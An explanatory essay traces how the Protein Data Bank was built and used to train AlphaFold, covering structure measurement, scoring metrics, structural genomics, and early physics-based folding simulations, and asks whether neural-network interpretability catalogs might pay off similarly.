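# From the Protein Data Bank to AlphaFold, and whether interpretability catalogs could pay off the same way

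## Background: protein structures, neural networks and catalogs of their parts

The Protein Data Bank (PDB), which dates from 1971, is a public archive of experimentally measured structures of proteins and other biological molecules. The company DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts protein structures. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have since begun to compile interpretability catalogs, which list the parts of a network and describe what each part appears to do. The PDB is a useful precedent for these catalogs because biologists have studied its structures to learn how proteins work and have also fed them to programs that predict new ones.

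### Sequence, structure and function

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. Every residue contributes a nitrogen, a carbon called the alpha carbon (Cα) and a second carbon to the backbone of the chain. Residues differ in their side chains, the groups of atoms that branch off at the alpha carbon. Some side chains carry an electric charge, some mix readily with water and some repel it. A protein's sequence is the order of its residues, which biologists write as a string of letters.

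A protein's structure is the arrangement of its atoms in space. Most protein chains fold into a compact shape, called the native structure, which is much the same for every copy of the chain. Short stretches of the chain coil into helices or lie side by side as sheets, and these pieces pack against one another. A long chain often forms several domains, which are compact units that can shift relative to one another.

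Two residues that are far apart in the sequence may lie side by side in the structure, and such a pair is called a contact. The working definition comes from CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a blind test held every two years. Two residues are in contact when their beta carbons, the first carbons of their side chains, are less than 8 ångströms apart (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). An ångström (Å) is one ten-billionth of a meter, and the alpha carbons of neighboring residues are about 3.8 Å apart. All the contacts in a chain of L residues fit in a table of L rows and L columns, with a 1 for each pair in contact and a 0 for every other pair. A reliable table rules out most shapes, because few arrangements of the chain bring all the listed pairs together at once.

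Shape matters because proteins work by fitting against other molecules. An enzyme speeds up a reaction by holding the reacting molecules in a pocket of the right shape, and an antibody binds to a virus whose surface fits its own. Proteins also transport molecules, take part in vision and photosynthesis, and make up skin, hair and tendon (Chan and Dill, 1993, *The Protein Folding Problem*). Small changes in shape can do great harm. Misfolded proteins are important in conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and type II diabetes (Dill and MacCallum, 2012, *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*). Not every protein has a single fixed shape, however. Nearly half of the proteins in eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, contain large disordered regions.

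Biologists measure protein structures in three main ways. In X-ray crystallography, they purify the protein, crystallize it, and record how the crystal scatters a beam of X-rays. They use the scattering pattern to compute a map of where the electrons are, then fit a model of the atoms into it. Getting a crystal is often the hardest step, and some proteins never crystallize. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) works on protein in solution. Biologists place the sample in a strong magnetic field, read signals from the atomic nuclei, and work out which atoms lie near each other. NMR needs no crystal, but it suits mainly small proteins. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze a thin film of the protein solution, photograph large numbers of single molecules with an electron beam, and combine the images into one three-dimensional map. This method suits large assemblies, but it requires expensive microscopes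 and careful sample preparation.

All three methods require pure protein, specialized equipment and skilled interpretation. John Moult, the biologist who chairs CASP, said in its press release *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) that working out the shape of just one protein can take years. Some small proteins take only days or weeks. Reading a sequence is much cheaper, which is why known sequences far outnumber known structures and why a program that could predict structure from sequence would be useful.

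### Three questions about folding

People often use "protein folding" to refer to several problems at once. Dill and MacCallum separate three: what final shape a given sequence takes, what route the chain follows to reach that shape so quickly, and which forces make the shape stable. A later review, *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, describes the first problem as computational, the second as kinetic and the third as thermodynamic.

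Structure prediction takes a protein's amino acid sequence and produces coordinates for its atoms. The program does not have to simulate how the protein folds in nature. If a new protein's sequence is close to that of a protein with a known structure, a modeler can copy the known shape, adjust it where the sequences differ, and get a good answer without calculating any forces.

Folding, in the strict sense, is the physical process that takes the chain from a loose, open state to its native structure. An account of folding would describe which parts form early, which intermediate shapes occur and how long each step takes. Dill and MacCallum want such an account to provide a general principle that applies to a broad range of proteins and explains, before anyone has seen the data, why proteins differ in their folding routes and speeds. A list of the events in one protein or one computer simulation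 would not be enough.

The forces that act on a protein are easier to list than to combine into a total. Hydrogen bonds hold helices and sheets together. Atoms in the folded protein pack tightly and attract one another weakly at close range. Some angles between neighboring backbone bonds are more favorable than others. Opposite charges attract and like charges repel. Side chains that repel water tend to end up in the core, away from the surrounding water, and Dill and MacCallum give this effect a leading role in determining the fold. Entropy opposes folding because a loose chain can take up an enormous number of shapes and a folded one very few, so the favorable forces must outweigh the loss of entropy. An energy function is a formula that combines such terms to score a candidate shape, with lower scores for more stable shapes.

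With an exact energy function and unlimited computing power, one could in principle answer all three questions by simulating the motion of every atom as the chain folds. Knowing the correct final shape, however, reveals little about the route and gives only indirect evidence about the forces. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi distinguishes between predicting the structure of one domain, of a whole protein, of a complex of several proteins, and of the main alternative shapes of a single protein. He treats the folding pathway as a completely different problem. For each kind of prediction, he also considers what information the program had, because predicting from one sequence alone is a different achievement from predicting with related sequences or known structures.

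### How to score a predicted structure

Assessors judge a prediction by comparing it with a measured structure that the predictor has not seen. One method is to lay one structure over the other and average the distances between matching atoms. The usual version, the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), squares each distance before averaging, so one badly placed loop can spoil the score of a prediction that is right everywhere else.

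GDT_TS (Global Distance Test, Total Score) avoids this by counting residues. The assessor superimposes the two structures and finds the percentage of residues whose alpha carbons lie within 1 Å of their measured positions, then does the same for 2, 4 and 8 Å. With P for each percentage, the formula in CASP's *Results Table HELP* amounts to:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Suppose a protein has 100 residues, and a prediction puts 45 of them within 1 Å, 65 within 2 Å, 85 within 4 Å and 97 within 8 Å. The score is the average of these four percentages, which is 73. A residue 30 Å out of place lowers the score no more than one 9 Å out of place, because both are beyond the largest limit. The assessor may use a different superposition for each distance, choosing the one that brings the most residues within it.

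The scale runs from 0 to 100, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that a random model typically scores between 20 and 30. Above about 50, the overall path of the chain is usually right, and above about 75, many of the atomic details are too. Near the top, errors in the measured structures begin to matter. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, treat a score above about 90 as competitive with experiment and consider 100 highly unlikely even for an excellent model. They equate 90 with an RMSD of roughly 1.5 Å and 80 with roughly 2.5 Å. Dill and MacCallum say a drug-discovery program needs errors of less than 2 to 3 Å, so the difference between 70 and 90 matters in practice.

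GDT_TS can mislead when a protein has more than one domain. If a prediction gets two domains right but the angle between them wrong, no single superposition fits both, and the score drops as though one domain were wrong. Mariani, Biasini and colleagues (2013), in *lDDT*, describe a score that needs no superposition, the local Distance Difference Test. The assessor takes every pair of atoms from different residues that lie within 15 Å of each other in the measured structure, and checks whether the prediction preserves the distance between them to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The score is the fraction of distances preserved, averaged over the four tolerances. If two atoms are 10 Å apart in the measured structure and 11.5 Å apart in the prediction, the pair passes at 2 and 4 Å and fails at 0.5 and 1 Å, so it contributes one half.

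The version called lDDT-Cα uses only the distances between alpha carbons. It runs from 0 to 1, although CASP and others often multiply lDDT scores by 100. A worthless prediction also scores above zero here, because almost any plausible protein contains helices and sheets in which some short distances come out right. Mariani and colleagues compared 200 pairs of proteins with unrelated folds and found a typical score of 0.20. When they kept the right fold but slid the sequence along it by many positions, the average was about 0.28 for one class of proteins rich in helices and 0.22 for one built from sheets. *QMEANDisCo*, a paper on estimating the quality of models, counts a residue as correctly modeled when its score exceeds 0.6. These figures come from the version that uses all atoms, so they are only a rough guide to lDDT-Cα, which is less strict.

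Neither GDT_TS nor lDDT-Cα directly assesses the side chains. Atoms other than alpha carbons make up almost 90% of a protein model, according to SWISS-MODEL's *lDDT Local Distance Difference Test*. A prediction can therefore score well on both measures and still misplace the atoms that line a binding pocket. Both also assess only the final shape, so even a perfect score is no evidence about the route by which the protein folds or the forces that drive folding.

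### Neural networks and catalogs of their parts

A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. To set the weights, engineers start with random values, run the network on an example whose right answer they know, measure the error, and change every weight slightly to reduce it. They repeat this many times over a set of examples called the training data.

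Predicting contacts between residues is one example. As Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe it, the input is information about a protein's sequence and related sequences, and the correct output is the table of contacts from its measured structure. After training on many known structures, the network can produce an approximate table for a protein whose structure nobody has measured. Each structure in the archive therefore supplies a correct answer for training, even if no biologist looks at it again.

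It is hard to tell what such a network has learned from its training. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* (Jänes and Beltrao, 2024) notes that researchers often describe these models as black boxes. Anyone who has the network's files can still read every weight and record the activations, which are the numbers inside the network while it processes an input. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. A large network produces a vast number of activations for a single sentence or protein, and the numbers have no labels. Protein science had nearly the opposite problem, because measurements were scarce and expensive but a set of atomic coordinates has a plain meaning.

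Interpretability is the field that tries to supply the missing labels for a neural network's parts. The network under study is called the subject model, and an interpretability catalog lists and describes its parts. These may be neurons, features or circuits. Neurons are the single units whose outputs make up a layer's activations. Features are directions in the activations that each appear to stand for one concept, and researchers often find them with a small additional network called a sparse autoencoder. Circuits are groups of connected parts that together carry out a step of the computation. A hypothetical entry for a model that writes text might identify one feature, give a dozen passages on which it is strongly active, and describe it as "names of rivers".

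Such catalogs might matter mainly because people can read them, or mainly because people can train tools on them. A reader hopes to understand the subject model, much as a biologist studies a structure to see how an enzyme works. Someone training a tool wants a program that takes a model's activations and reports what they represent, including activations that no cataloger has described. The PDB has served both purposes. Dill and MacCallum credit it with much of the insight into the forces of folding and much of the improvement in prediction.

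What is worth building depends on whether the catalog is meant for human readers or for training. For readers, a short catalog of well-explained circuits may be better than millions of one-line entries. For training, coverage and a uniform format matter more, and an entry can be useful even if no one reads it. Accuracy matters for both uses. A PDB entry records a measurement that another laboratory can repeat, whereas a description in an interpretability catalog is someone's interpretation of what a part does. A tool that learns from mistaken descriptions will tend to repeat the mistakes.

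## 1971 to 2026: how the Protein Data Bank was built

### The founding

By the end of the 1960s crystallographers had worked out the structures of a little more than a dozen proteins. Anyone who wanted to study one on a computer had to get its coordinates, the three numbers that place each atom in space, from the laboratory that had measured them. Laboratories mailed coordinates to one another on punched cards, one atom to a card. A protein the size of myoglobin took more than 1,000 cards, as the crystallographer Helen Berman recalls in *The Protein Data Bank* (2008).

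Berman was one of several young scientists who wanted a central collection. She discussed the idea with Edgar Meyer, Gerson Cohen and others at a meeting of the American Crystallographic Association in 1970, and a larger group wrote a petition the next year. Later in 1971, the leading protein crystallographers met at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. Max Perutz, who had solved the structure of hemoglobin, called an informal session there on how to collect and distribute the data. Walter Hamilton, a chemist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, volunteered to set up an American data bank, and Olga Kennard of the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre in England agreed to collaborate. *Nature New Biology* published the announcement in October. The archive began with seven structures, according to *The role of structural bioinformatics resources in the era of integrative structural biology*.

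The archive stayed small for years. By 1973 it offered nine proteins on magnetic tape, and its organizers warned in the International Union of Crystallography's *Notes and News* that its usefulness would depend on crystallographers sending data. Hamilton died that year, and his colleague Tom Koetzle took over. By January 1976 the archive had 23 structures, a $33,000 grant from the National Science Foundation, and users in 31 laboratories.

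### The campaign for compulsory deposition

Deposition was voluntary at first. Supporters of the archive wrote to or telephoned scientists who had just published structures to ask for their coordinates. Many scientists did not want to share because they feared losing control of their work, according to the summary of the Science History Institute's *Oral history interview with Helen M. Berman* (2000). A rival with the coordinates could start follow-up research immediately.

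During the 1980s, some senior crystallographers began to argue that withholding coordinates was wrong. Richard Dickerson wrote letters to colleagues and journals, and Fred Richards circulated a petition that almost 200 colleagues signed, according to *The data universe of structural biology*. AIDS made the matter more urgent. In Zierler's *Interview of Helen Berman* (2020), Berman remembers the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, calling to ask how it could be sure that HIV structural data would be available if it paid for the work. She adds that even drug companies eventually released such data.

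Several committees spent years deciding what authors should deposit and when. In 1989 the International Union of Crystallography published guidelines that asked for coordinates at the time of publication, with up to a year's delay before release. For structure factors, the processed X-ray measurements behind a crystal structure, it allowed up to four years. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of the NIH, then made data sharing a condition of its grants, and journals followed one by one. In the podcast *Episode 2, Predicting protein structure*, Berman says that the Union's own journals were first, then the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* and eventually *Nature* and *Science*, and that people always deposited after that.

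The archive later tightened its own requirements. It made structure factors compulsory for crystal structures in 2008, added a similar rule for NMR in 2010, and began to require the maps behind cryo-electron microscopy structures in 2016. *Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* (Joosten, Soueidan and colleagues, 2013) reports that 99.8% of the crystal structures submitted in 2011–2013 came with their experimental data. Other scientists can use those data to recompute the electron density map and check whether the atoms fit it. The rules also made the archive a better sample of the field, because it came to hold almost everything that crystallographers published rather than only the structures of the most willing laboratories.

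### New managers, a common format and shared checks

By the late 1980s many crystallographers were unhappy with how Brookhaven ran the archive, and the funding agencies opened its management to competition. Joel Sussman, whom Brookhaven had hired to stabilize the archive, beat Berman in the first competition. Berman won the second in 1998 with the Research Collaboratory for Structural Bioinformatics (RCSB), a consortium of Rutgers University, the San Diego Supercomputer Center and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The consortium took over about 9,000 structures, as Berman (2012) recalls in *Memoir*.

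In 2003 the RCSB and data centers in England and Japan formed the Worldwide Protein Data Bank. They agreed to process entries by the same rules and to distribute identical copies of one archive. *Anticipating innovations in structural biology* (Berman, Lawson and colleagues, 2018) reports that this was hard at first because the centers used different software. The centers regularly exchanged and rechecked entries until a common deposition system went into use in 2014.

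They also had to replace the file format. The original, from 1976, followed the layout of an 80-column punched card. People could read it easily, but its fixed columns limited the number of atoms and residues in a file, so depositors had to split a very large structure, such as a ribosome (the assembly that builds proteins in the cell), across several files. Some definitions were vague, and programmers had to guess how items in a file were related. In 1990 the International Union of Crystallography set up a group to design a format that a computer could interpret without such guesses. By 1996 the group had written more than 3,000 definitions for the new format, called mmCIF. Crystallographers adopted it slowly, and the archive made it the master format only in 2011. Young and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive*, expect the archive to run out of four-character entry codes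 by 2028. From about July 21, 2027, it will release entries only under 12-character codes, which do not fit the old format.

Curators and software check every new entry. Curators compare the sequence with public sequence databases, confirm the organism it came from, and standardize the names of small molecules. Software tests whether the bond lengths and angles are plausible, whether any atoms collide, and how well each residue of a crystal structure fits the X-ray data. The worldwide partnership strengthened these tests after allegations that twelve published structures were fabrications. In 2008 it convened a group of crystallographers, who tried the available methods on the whole archive and found that the methods could identify the suspect entries. Depositors, journal reviewers and users now receive a report on the quality of each structure. The checks cannot guarantee that a structure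 is right, but they let programmers treat entries from different laboratories and decades as the same kind of data.

The archive's decision to separate purely computational models from measured structures now looks especially important. It used to include some of these models, but in 2005 a workshop of modelers and experimentalists recommended keeping them apart, and the archive later moved them to a separate place. Berman says in the podcast that AlphaFold would never have succeeded otherwise. Her concern is sound, because a network trained on unmarked predictions would learn earlier programs' mistakes as if they were measurements. But "never" is harder to defend, since AlphaFold's developers could have filtered out any labeled models.

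### Growth and cost

The counts below for 1979 to 2009 come from Berman and colleagues, and the latest count comes from the newsletter of the archive's US data center, RCSB PDB (2026).

| Date | Structures in the archive |
|---|---|
| 1971 | 7 |
| 1979 | 53 |
| 1989 | 365 |
| 1999 | 10,963 |
| 2009 | 61,812 |
| October 1, 2026 | 260,724 |

The archive grew thirtyfold between 1989 and 1999. Compulsory deposition helped, and crystallographers had also become much faster. With cloned genes they could produce large quantities of a protein without extracting it from animal tissue. Synchrotrons, large particle accelerators, gave them far more intense X-rays, and flash freezing kept crystals from decaying in the beam. Growth later became roughly linear, as researchers used up the easier targets and moved to more complex ones. In recent years cryo-electron microscopy has contributed much of the growth.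 By October 2026 it accounted for 37,303 entries, compared with 207,774 for X-ray crystallography and 14,849 for NMR.

Replacing the 214,070 structures in the archive in 2023 would have cost about $21 billion, or roughly $100,000 each, according to the US data center's figures for that year. Laboratories may have spent more or less than this to determine them the first time. The center spent only about $420 to process each new structure and about $10 a year to preserve each existing one. Almost all the cost of what became AlphaFold's training data was therefore for the experiments, most of which scientists had carried out for other reasons.

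### Structural genomics

Laboratories had traditionally chosen proteins for their biological interest. In the 1990s genome projects began producing sequences for huge numbers of proteins that nobody had studied, and some scientists proposed a more systematic approach, which became known as structural genomics. In 1996 the geneticist Eric Lander listed identifying "all basic protein shapes" among ten goals for biology (Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2022, *The evolution of structural genomics*).

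The plan relied on protein families, which are groups of proteins with related sequences and therefore similar shapes. Researchers would sort the known sequences into families, measure the structure of at least one member of each, and use it to model the others. To avoid repeating earlier work, they looked for proteins whose sequences were less than 30% identical to any in the archive. A structure was valuable partly for how many other proteins researchers could model from it, even if the protein itself was obscure.

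The largest US program was the Protein Structure Initiative, which the NIH launched in 2000. Michalska and Joachimiak (2021), in *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank*, divide its history into three phases:

- From 2000 to 2005, nine centers developed automated methods and determined more than 1,100 structures. Over 700 of these met the 30% test.
- In the second phase, four large production centers did much of the work. The program's total passed 4,800 structures, and 85% of them met the test.
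- From 2010 to 2015, the centers worked with other biologists on particular problems, including protein complexes and proteins that sit in cell membranes.

Published totals for the whole program differ. Michalska and Joachimiak report more than 9,400 structures, while Berman and colleagues count 6,920 by mid-2017, or just over 5% of the archive. At the archive's average replacement cost of $100,000 per structure, the lower total would be worth nearly $700 million. That figure gives a rough idea of the program's scale but is not its budget, and the program lowered the cost of each structure.

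Japan had an even more ambitious program, Protein 3000, which set out to solve at least 3,000 structures in five years and produced 3,199. Standley and colleagues credit it with structures for 1,192 new protein families, compared with 597 for the US initiative by the same measure. It was the most expensive life-science project the Japanese government had ever funded, and critics writing in the scientific press attacked how the money was distributed.

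Supporters' main difficulty was that many of the new structures had no immediate use. Researchers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar proteins, so they often had no idea what the proteins did. Some scientists also feared that mass production would lower quality, but Berman and colleagues report that quality improved. The US initiative still ended in 2015. In the podcast, Berman calls this a big mistake.

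Standley and colleagues describe a structure that became useful later. Researchers had found that mice without a certain gene developed severe immune disease, but did not know what the gene's protein did. When Standley tried to model part of the protein, it weakly matched a structure from Protein 3000, whose function was also unknown. The residues the two proteins shared formed a cluster that also occurs where certain enzymes cut RNA. Standley and colleagues guessed that the immune protein cuts RNA too, and experiments confirmed it. A laboratory that studied only proteins of known importance would probably never have measured the Protein 3000 structure.

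After AlphaFold, supporters of structural genomics made a broader argument. Standley and colleagues say that deep learning depended on the archive's coverage of protein families, which structural genomics had aimed to provide, and that critics of Protein 3000 judged it too soon. Michalska and Joachimiak also say that the new folds improved the training data. All three have a stake in the matter, since Standley worked at the Japanese data center during Protein 3000 and Michalska and Joachimiak work at a structural genomics center. They make a good case that variety in the archive was valuable, but they do not establish that AlphaFold needed these particular structures or that the programs were the cheapest way to obtain them. Experiments that train networks on less of the archive could test whether AlphaFold needed them.

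### What the archive leaves out

Even with these programs, the archive never came close to covering all proteins. It has experimental structures for only about 4% of the proteins in Arabidopsis, a small plant that geneticists have studied intensively.

One reason is that many proteins are hard to measure. The centers of the Protein Structure Initiative studied more than 330,000 targets. If these produced 6,920 structures, the yield was about 2%, although the centers may have dropped some targets for reasons other than failure. Researchers succeeded more often with proteins they could produce in quantity, purify and crystallize. Membrane proteins are especially difficult, and nine specialized centers determined only 160 structures of them between 2010 and 2015. Crystallography accounts for about four-fifths of all entries, so its limits have shaped the whole collection. Disordered regions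 are also underrepresented, because their shape varies from molecule to molecule and they don't show up clearly in the electron density map.

The other reason is that laboratories work on what interests them and what funders will support. Between 2003 and 2007 an international effort on the SARS virus produced about 20 structures. The virus that causes COVID-19 has a similar set of proteins, and researchers have deposited more than 4,600 structures of them.

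Many entries are close copies of one another. Berman and colleagues counted 566 structures of variants of a single enzyme, the lysozyme of a virus called T4, and more than 250 of an HIV enzyme with various small molecules attached. As early as 1992, researchers found about sevenfold redundancy in the archive's sequences. Most of these entries were still useful. The lysozyme structures helped biologists study how single mutations affect folding and activity, and the HIV structures helped companies design drugs. For predicting the shapes of new proteins, however, 566 versions of one enzyme are far less useful than 566 unrelated proteins, so the total number of entries overstates the variety of protein shapes a network can learn from.

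### What the builders expected

Berman was thinking about predicting protein structures before the archive existed. As a graduate student in 1966, when scientists had solved about five protein structures, she had to write a hypothetical grant proposal for an examination. She proposed to compare the sequences and structures of known proteins, find stretches that recurred, make them as separate molecules and see whether they kept their shapes. An examiner objected that a short piece would not fold as it does inside a whole protein, and she now agrees. But the project would have required coordinates from many laboratories, and she began to press for a data bank.

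In the podcast, recorded after AlphaFold's success, Berman says that predicting structure from sequence was precisely why the field needed the archive. Earlier evidence supports her account, which might otherwise be put down to hindsight. According to the summary of her oral history from 2000, she had long believed that archived structures would allow researchers to predict new ones "instead of relying on theoretical calculations". She was less confident about the timing, writing in her 2008 history only that it would "perhaps someday" be possible to predict structure from sequence.

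Others wanted an archive for different reasons. Edgar Meyer had written a program that drew molecules of up to 256 atoms as red and green three-dimensional images on a television monitor. In a memoir for the American Crystallographic Association, he describes this work as crucial to the archive's founding. Some early depositors wanted a safe place for their data, or hoped that someone else would catch serious errors in it. Most early users were crystallographers who compared other people's structures with their own.

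There is little sign that any of the founders imagined training a neural network on the archive. Berman's student proposal was for a human scientist to search for patterns, and the structural genomics programs expected to model new proteins on known relatives. The founders did anticipate that a large, open collection might make prediction possible without a full theory of folding. The archive's managers also left people free to use it in ways the managers had not planned. While still at Rutgers, Berman noticed enormous downloads to London, New York and San Francisco on a display of the archive's traffic. She suspected that somebody expected to make money from the data, but the staff did not discourage it.

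Scientists are now starting data collections whose stated purpose is to train AI models. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (2026) describes two. Ligand-AI, a project of the drug company Pfizer, the Structural Genomics Consortium and their partners, is producing open data on how proteins interact with billions of small molecules. In OpenBind, scientists at Diamond Light Source, a British synchrotron, plan to determine structures of proteins with small molecules attached and to measure how tightly the molecules bind. They hope other facilities will join and that together they will eventually solve half a million structures, almost twice as many as the Protein Data Bank has gathered in 55 years.

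## 1961 to 2011: predicting structure from the physics of folding

Ten years before the Protein Data Bank opened, biochemists showed that an unfolded enzyme could return to its native structure in a test tube, without help from the cell. This suggested that a protein's sequence and the laws of physics determine its structure, and that a good enough calculation could predict the structure from the sequence.

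### Anfinsen's experiments

Christian Anfinsen's group at the National Institutes of Health worked on ribonuclease, an enzyme from the cow pancreas that cuts RNA. Eight of its 124 residues are cysteines, whose sulfur atoms can pair to form disulfide bonds. The group put the enzyme in a concentrated solution of urea, which unfolds proteins, and added a chemical that breaks disulfide bonds. The enzyme stopped working. When they removed the urea and let the bonds re-form slowly in air, it worked again. *An Outlook on the Complexity of Protein Morphogenesis in Health and Disease* (2022) dates the birth of the protein-folding problem to the publication of this result on September 15, 1961.

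Eight cysteines can form four pairs in 105 ways (7 × 5 × 3 × 1), and only one of these is native. Anfinsen's Nobel lecture, *Studies on the Principles That Govern the Folding of Protein Chains* (1972), describes a further test. His group let the bonds re-form while the urea was still present, so no folded structure guided the pairing. The "scrambled" product had about 1% of the normal activity, roughly what one would expect if one molecule in 105 had the right pairs by chance. The group then removed the urea and added a small amount of a chemical that lets disulfide bonds rearrange. The mixture gradually turned into normal ribonuclease. Since that chemical doesn't specify which pairs are correct, the information must have been in the chain.

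Anfinsen concluded that a protein's native structure, in its normal surroundings, is the one that minimizes the free energy of the whole system, including the surrounding water. Free energy is roughly energy minus temperature times entropy. If Anfinsen's "thermodynamic hypothesis" is right, predicting structure means finding the minimum of a function, and a modeler can ignore how the chain gets there. Anfinsen thought that theory and the growing number of known structures were beginning to make such prediction realistic.

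Insulin is an exception. Cells make it by cutting a piece out of a longer chain after the chain's disulfide bonds have formed, and the finished hormone becomes disordered if an enzyme lets those bonds rearrange. Dill, Ozkan and colleagues (2008), in a review also called *The Protein Folding Problem*, list insulin and a few other proteins as rare cases in which the working form is trapped above the free-energy minimum. *Is Protein Folding a Thermodynamically Unfavorable, Active, Energy-Dependent Process?* (2022) disputes the hypothesis in general.

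*The Anfinsen Dogma* (2022) reports a repeat of the original experiment in which ribonuclease did not fully recover in air alone. It recovered fully only in a solution that lets wrong disulfide bonds rearrange. This changes the textbook story but not the main inference, because the scrambled enzyme had recovered under such conditions.

### Levinthal's count and the funnel

Even if the native structure has the lowest free energy, the chain still has to reach it. Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, estimated that a protein of 150 residues has 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, even when its angles are measured only to a tenth of a radian. Because proteins fold in seconds, he estimated that a chain could pass through at most about 10⁸ shapes as it folds.

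*Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) gives the standard version of the argument. A chain of 101 residues has 100 links between neighbors. If each link can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. At 10¹³ shapes a second, it would need about 10²⁷ years to try them all, around 10¹⁷ times the age of the universe.

Levinthal inferred that proteins do not search through possible structures at random. He proposed that neighboring residues quickly form stable local structures, which then guide the rest of the chain. He also doubted that the native structure had to be the one of lowest free energy, since a chain could settle in a deep enough energy minimum along the way. His evidence was a bacterial enzyme that refolded best at 37°C but, once folded, was stable up to 90°C. A mutant version refolded only below 37°C and was just as stable afterward.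 The slow step turned out to be two folded chains pairing up, so the enzyme was weak evidence about how a single chain folds.

The count assumes that every shape is as likely as every other until the chain happens on the right one. Zwanzig and colleagues dropped this assumption in a deliberately simple model. Each link is either right or wrong and flips at random, but a wrong link costs extra energy U. For N links, the average time to get them all right is approximately

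time = (1 + K)ᴺ / (N k₀), where K = 2e^(−U/kT)

Here k₀ is the rate at which a right link goes wrong, 2 is the number of wrong positions, and kT is a measure of thermal energy, about 0.6 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) at room temperature. With no penalty, K is 2 and the formula contains Levinthal's 3¹⁰⁰. With a penalty of 2kT, comparable to the strength of a weak hydrogen bond, K falls to 0.27, and 1.27¹⁰⁰ is only about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. If a wrong link corrects itself at a rate of a billion times a second, the chain then folds in about one second. Real links do not flip independently, so the model reveals little about any actual protein, but it shows that a small bias can be enough to make folding fast.

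Energy landscape theory extends this idea to realistic chains. *From Levinthal to pathways to funnels* (Dill and Chan, 1997) describes a surface on which each point is one shape of the chain and the point's height is the energy of that shape, including its interactions with water but leaving out the chain's entropy. Levinthal's random search corresponds to a flat golf course with a single hole. Dill and Chan argue that a protein's landscape is more like a funnel. Open, high-energy shapes are numerous and form the wide rim. As the chain becomes more compact and makes more favorable contacts, its energy falls and fewer shapes remain available, until it reaches the native structure at the bottom.

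Different molecules start at different points on the funnel's rim and take different routes down. They can all reach the lowest point, as Anfinsen's hypothesis requires, and do so quickly. Real funnels have bumps, and a protein whose funnel has deep side valleys folds slowly because its molecules get stuck in misfolded shapes.

The funnel explains how a fast search is possible, but not what structure lies at the bottom for a new sequence. Zwanzig and colleagues defined one position of each link as correct. To predict an unknown structure, a modeler needs an energy function accurate enough to put the bottom of the funnel in the right place.

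### Force fields and molecular dynamics

The energy function in a physical simulation of a protein goes by the name of force field. A typical one treats atoms as balls with fixed electric charges and adds up five kinds of energy:

E = Σ K₁(b − b₀)² + Σ K₂(θ − θ₀)² + Σ K₃[1 + cos(nφ − δ)] + Σ ε[(R/r)¹² − 2(R/r)⁶] + Σ C q₁q₂/r

- **Bond lengths.** Each chemical bond acts like a spring. The energy rises as its length b departs from the resting length b₀.
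- **Bond angles.** The angle θ between two neighboring bonds has a resting value θ₀ and resists bending in the same way.
- **Twists.** Part of the chain can rotate about a bond by an angle φ. The cosine gives n favorable positions in each full turn, δ sets where they are, and K₃ sets how strongly the bond prefers them.
- **Contact between atoms.** Two atoms at a distance r attract each other weakly until r equals R, where the energy reaches its lowest value of −ε. If they move closer, the energy soon rises very steeply.
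- **Electric charge.** Charges q₁ and q₂ attract or repel according to their signs, and C is a constant that sets the units.

Researchers choose the constants to fit quantum-mechanical calculations and measurements, mostly on small molecules. The formula has no term for the tendency of oily side chains to avoid water, but that effect should emerge from the last two terms if the simulation includes thousands of individual water molecules.

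Molecular dynamics uses the force field to move the atoms. The program first computes the force F on each atom, which is the slope of the energy with respect to the atom's position, with the sign reversed. It then updates the velocity v and position x of each atom over a short time step Δt:

new v = v + (F/m)Δt
new x = x + (new v)Δt

Here m is the atom's mass. The program recomputes all the forces at the new positions and repeats the cycle, usually with small adjustments that hold the temperature steady. Some simulations, such as those in *The Role of Non-Native Interactions in the Folding of Knotted Proteins*, instead leave out the velocity and add a random kick at each step to represent collisions with water.

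The time step has to be short, about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), because chemical bonds vibrate fast. One microsecond of folding therefore takes 500 million steps, and one millisecond takes 500 billion.

The formula gives the energy of a single arrangement of atoms, whereas Anfinsen's hypothesis concerns free energy. Researchers can estimate the difference in free energy between the folded and unfolded states by measuring how much time the protein spends in each during a long simulation. If a protein is folded 99% of the time at room temperature, its folded state is lower in free energy by kT × ln 99, or about 2.7 kcal/mol. The estimate is reliable only if the protein folds and unfolds many times during the simulation.

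### Simulations that folded small proteins

In the mid-1980s researchers applied such methods to a chain of five residues. In 1998 Yong Duan and Peter Kollman simulated a 36-residue piece of the protein villin, in water, for nearly a microsecond. The piece collapsed to a shape 4.5 Å from the measured structure. Three groups, including Duan's, later folded the 20-residue Trp-cage to within about 1 Å of its measured structure, and Duan and a colleague folded a 47-residue three-helix bundle to within 2 Å, according to Dill, Ozkan and colleagues.

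Vijay Pande's group set up Folding@home, which ran simulations on volunteers' idle home computers. Home computers cannot share one long simulation efficiently, because each step depends on the one before, but they can run many short simulations independently. If a protein takes 10 microseconds to fold on average, 10,000 runs of 20 nanoseconds each should contain about 20 folding events, provided that folding is a single random jump that could occur at any moment. When folding has several stages, very short runs miss most of it or catch only unusually fast routes, and researchers have to use statistics to reconstruct the whole process. Pande's group used the system to study how the protein villin folds, and the simulations reached high-resolution structures of it.

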